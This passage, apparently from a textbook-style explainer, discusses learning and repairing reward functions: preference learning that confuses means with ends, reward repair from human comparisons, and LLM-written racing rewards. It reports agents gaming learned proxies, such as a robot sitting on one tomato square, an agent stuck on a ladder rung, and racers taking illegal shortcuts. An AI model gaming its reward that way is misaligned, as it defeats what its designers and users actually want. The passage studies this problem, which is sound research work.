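An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from a fully informed choice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, a helpful assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but one that misreads her choice would serve more vegetables.

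The formula for comparisons can cause this error because it assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards inside it. People also consider what is likely to happen next. A passenger who wants to catch a train prefers a clip that ends on the platform to one that ends in the car park, even though standing on a platform has no value in itself. Marklund and colleagues model this by adding the rewards in the clip to the value of its final state, meaning the reward a person expects to follow from that state. They prove that if people choose this way, and each comparison is between two single moves from the same state, the network learns each state's value instead of its reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

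Marklund and colleagues show with a three-state example that this can be disastrous, even though a reward for reaching the platform should help the agent catch the train. A shuttle bus with a 100-minute round trip illustrates the same point. The bus drives for 98 minutes, which is worth 0. It then queues outside the station for a minute, which is worth $-1$, and sets its passengers down in the last minute, which is worth 100. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the queue 5 points per minute, a twentieth of the reward for setting passengers down.

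| Behaviour | True reward per minute | Learned reward per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the round trip | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Stay in the queue for ever | −1 | 5 |

The bus never leaves the queue. Any learned reward above about 1.01 for queueing keeps it there, so an error of just over two points is enough, even though delivering the passengers is worth 100.

The error is this serious only when the state that people really want is hard to revisit and the agent can easily stay at a step on the way there that earns little true reward. The proof covers only the three-state example, but agents have got stuck in the same way. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. In a 2018 study, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

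With potential-based shaping and no discounting, the bus would earn points once for joining the queue and nothing for waiting in it. The learned reward gives the bus those points again every minute it waits.

The same human habit can be useful. In Enduro, people tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the agent they taught outperformed one trained with a similar algorithm on the game's own score.

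### Repairing a written reward

Learning a reward from scratch discards whatever the designers got right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that keeps the written reward and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, an agent trains on the current reward, and a person compares its runs with those of a reference policy. If the written reward ranks two runs as the person does, the method is designed to leave it unchanged. If the ranking is wrong, the method favours lowering the reward for the worse run over raising it for the better one.

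The three routes show why. Suppose the reference policy takes the ring road, and someone comparing the two trips prefers the ring road to the footpath. The correction has to reverse the ranking of the two routes, which it can do in two ways.

| Total reward | Ring road | Main street | Footpath | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | −12 | −9 | −6 | Footpath |
| Footpath lowered | −12 | −9 | −13 | Main street |
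| Ring road raised | −5 | −9 | −6 | Ring road |

After a single comparison, lowering the footpath's value leads the vehicle to the main street, the best route, although the comparison didn't include it. Raising the ring road's value instead makes the vehicle copy the reference policy.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on three of the simulators with faulty proxies that Pan and colleagues had used (the highway merge, COVID-19 and insulin) and on a grid where a robot waters tomatoes. After two corrections, it did substantially better than every alternative in three of the four. In the fourth, the highway merge, it matched a method that learned the reward from scratch. It eventually beat the reference policy in all four. It worked almost as well with a reference policy that acted at random as with a sensible one.

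The researchers generated these comparisons from the true reward, with some random errors, instead of asking real experts, who would have cost too much. Each round took 361 comparisons for the merge and tomato tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for COVID-19. The 361 came from pairing each of 19 runs of one policy with each of 19 runs of the other, so a person would have to watch only 38 runs, but would still have to judge all the pairs consistently. Performance in the tomato grid suffered when the researchers doubled the noise, which would, for example, reduce the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 75%.

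The alternative, learning a reward function from scratch, failed in the tomato grid. After 1,800 comparisons, the network had learned that people prefer runs that visit more tomatoes, and it rewarded the robot for being on any square with a tomato, so the robot stayed on one such square. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain this as a confusion of means with ends.

Their own method can stop improving too early. Suppose another route, past a school, takes 8 minutes, and people like it better than the ring road but less than the main street. Once the footpath's reward has dropped, the vehicle drives past the school. People prefer this to the ring road, and it also earns a higher reward, so the reward is not corrected again and the vehicle never tries the main street. The researchers describe the same weakness in a small example. A version that explores more could avoid it, but they did not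 use that version in their experiments.

The repaired reward is still a proxy. When the researchers trained new agents on it for longer than during the repair, the results at the merge and for COVID-19 held steady or improved, but the insulin agent eventually got worse. The method also failed in the tomato grid when it started from a random reward, so the designers' first attempt must be at least partly right.

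### Rewards written by a language model

A language model can write the reward. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) gave a model this mission for a realistic racing game: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

In each round, the model writes ten reward functions as code. A filter keeps the five that best fit earlier judgements, and an agent trains on each. A second model, which can process video, compares the agents' races in pairs and picks a winner. One of the researchers then watches the winner and writes comments, which the first model uses in the next round. After four rounds, a final agent trains for longer on the best reward function.

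The benchmark was GT Sophy, a program that has beaten top human players. Experts had refined its reward over time. Ma and colleagues counted an agent as valid if it spent no more time off the track or touching other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. They ran each version of their system ten times.

| Version | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
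| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full system with a language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The language model could write an excellent reward, but without a person's comments most of its agents raced too roughly or left the track too much. The comparisons between agents needed less human help. The video model agreed with people 74% of the time, and people agreed with one another 79% of the time. (The filter probably contributed little, since it needed about 100 earlier comparisons to be comfortably better than guessing and the system collected only ten per round.)

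People also decided what counted as clean racing. Ma and colleagues had to include time off the track in their test because some agents took illegal shortcuts, much as the vehicle did in the park. A ranking based only on collisions and finishing places would have placed those agents too high. The experiments used one car on one track, where a serious mistake could do no worse than lose a race.

### What each method asks of people

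| Method | What people provide | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | One written reward and the settings it was meant for | The reward works well in those settings |
| Learning from comparisons | Hundreds or thousands of judgements of short clips | People can see what matters, and judge only what happens in the clip |
| Reward repair | A written reward, a reference policy and hundreds or thousands of judgements of long runs | The written reward is partly right and the judgements are fairly accurate |
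| Rewards from a language model | A sentence, comments after each round and a test of the result | The model understands the sentence and judges races roughly as people do |

Inverse reward design requires the least work from people, but it only makes the vehicle cautious in unfamiliar places. The other methods can teach the agent what to do there, as long as someone keeps watching. The Gran Turismo system needs little human work because a machine makes the comparisons, but it trains five agents per round, which takes a lot of computing.

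### Does learning the reward only move the problem?

Dragan describes how researchers stopped writing rewards by hand and began learning them from people, and concludes that "the problem is not solved". The agent still maximises a proxy, and it can exploit a learned proxy as readily as a written one. The hand in front of the camera and the robot on its single tomato both exploited learned proxies.

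Still, the new problem can be much smaller, because designers have to foresee what the agent might do to write a good reward, but only have to recognise that something is wrong to judge a clip. Someone who saw the vehicle driving among walkers would object at once, even if nobody had thought of parks when writing the reward. They would also object to the car that stops on the ramp and never merges, provided the clip is long enough to show it isn't just waiting for a gap.

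Learning from people helps least when they can't see the harm, as with the restaurant booking, or rarely see it. The 5,500 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used for an Atari game cover about five hours of play. Five hours of ordinary driving would be very unlikely to include a crash, so the learned reward might have no penalty for crashing.

Adding staged crashes to the clips would not fully solve this. Everyone would prefer the clip without the crash, whether they thought a crash was 20 or 20,000 points worse, and the formula predicts practically the same choices in both cases. The network would learn that crashes are bad, but not how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to avoid one. To learn that number from comparisons, designers would have to ask people about risks, such as whether they would accept a slower trip for a slightly lower chance of a crash. Otherwise, designers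 would have to set the penalty themselves, for instance from the value of a statistical life.
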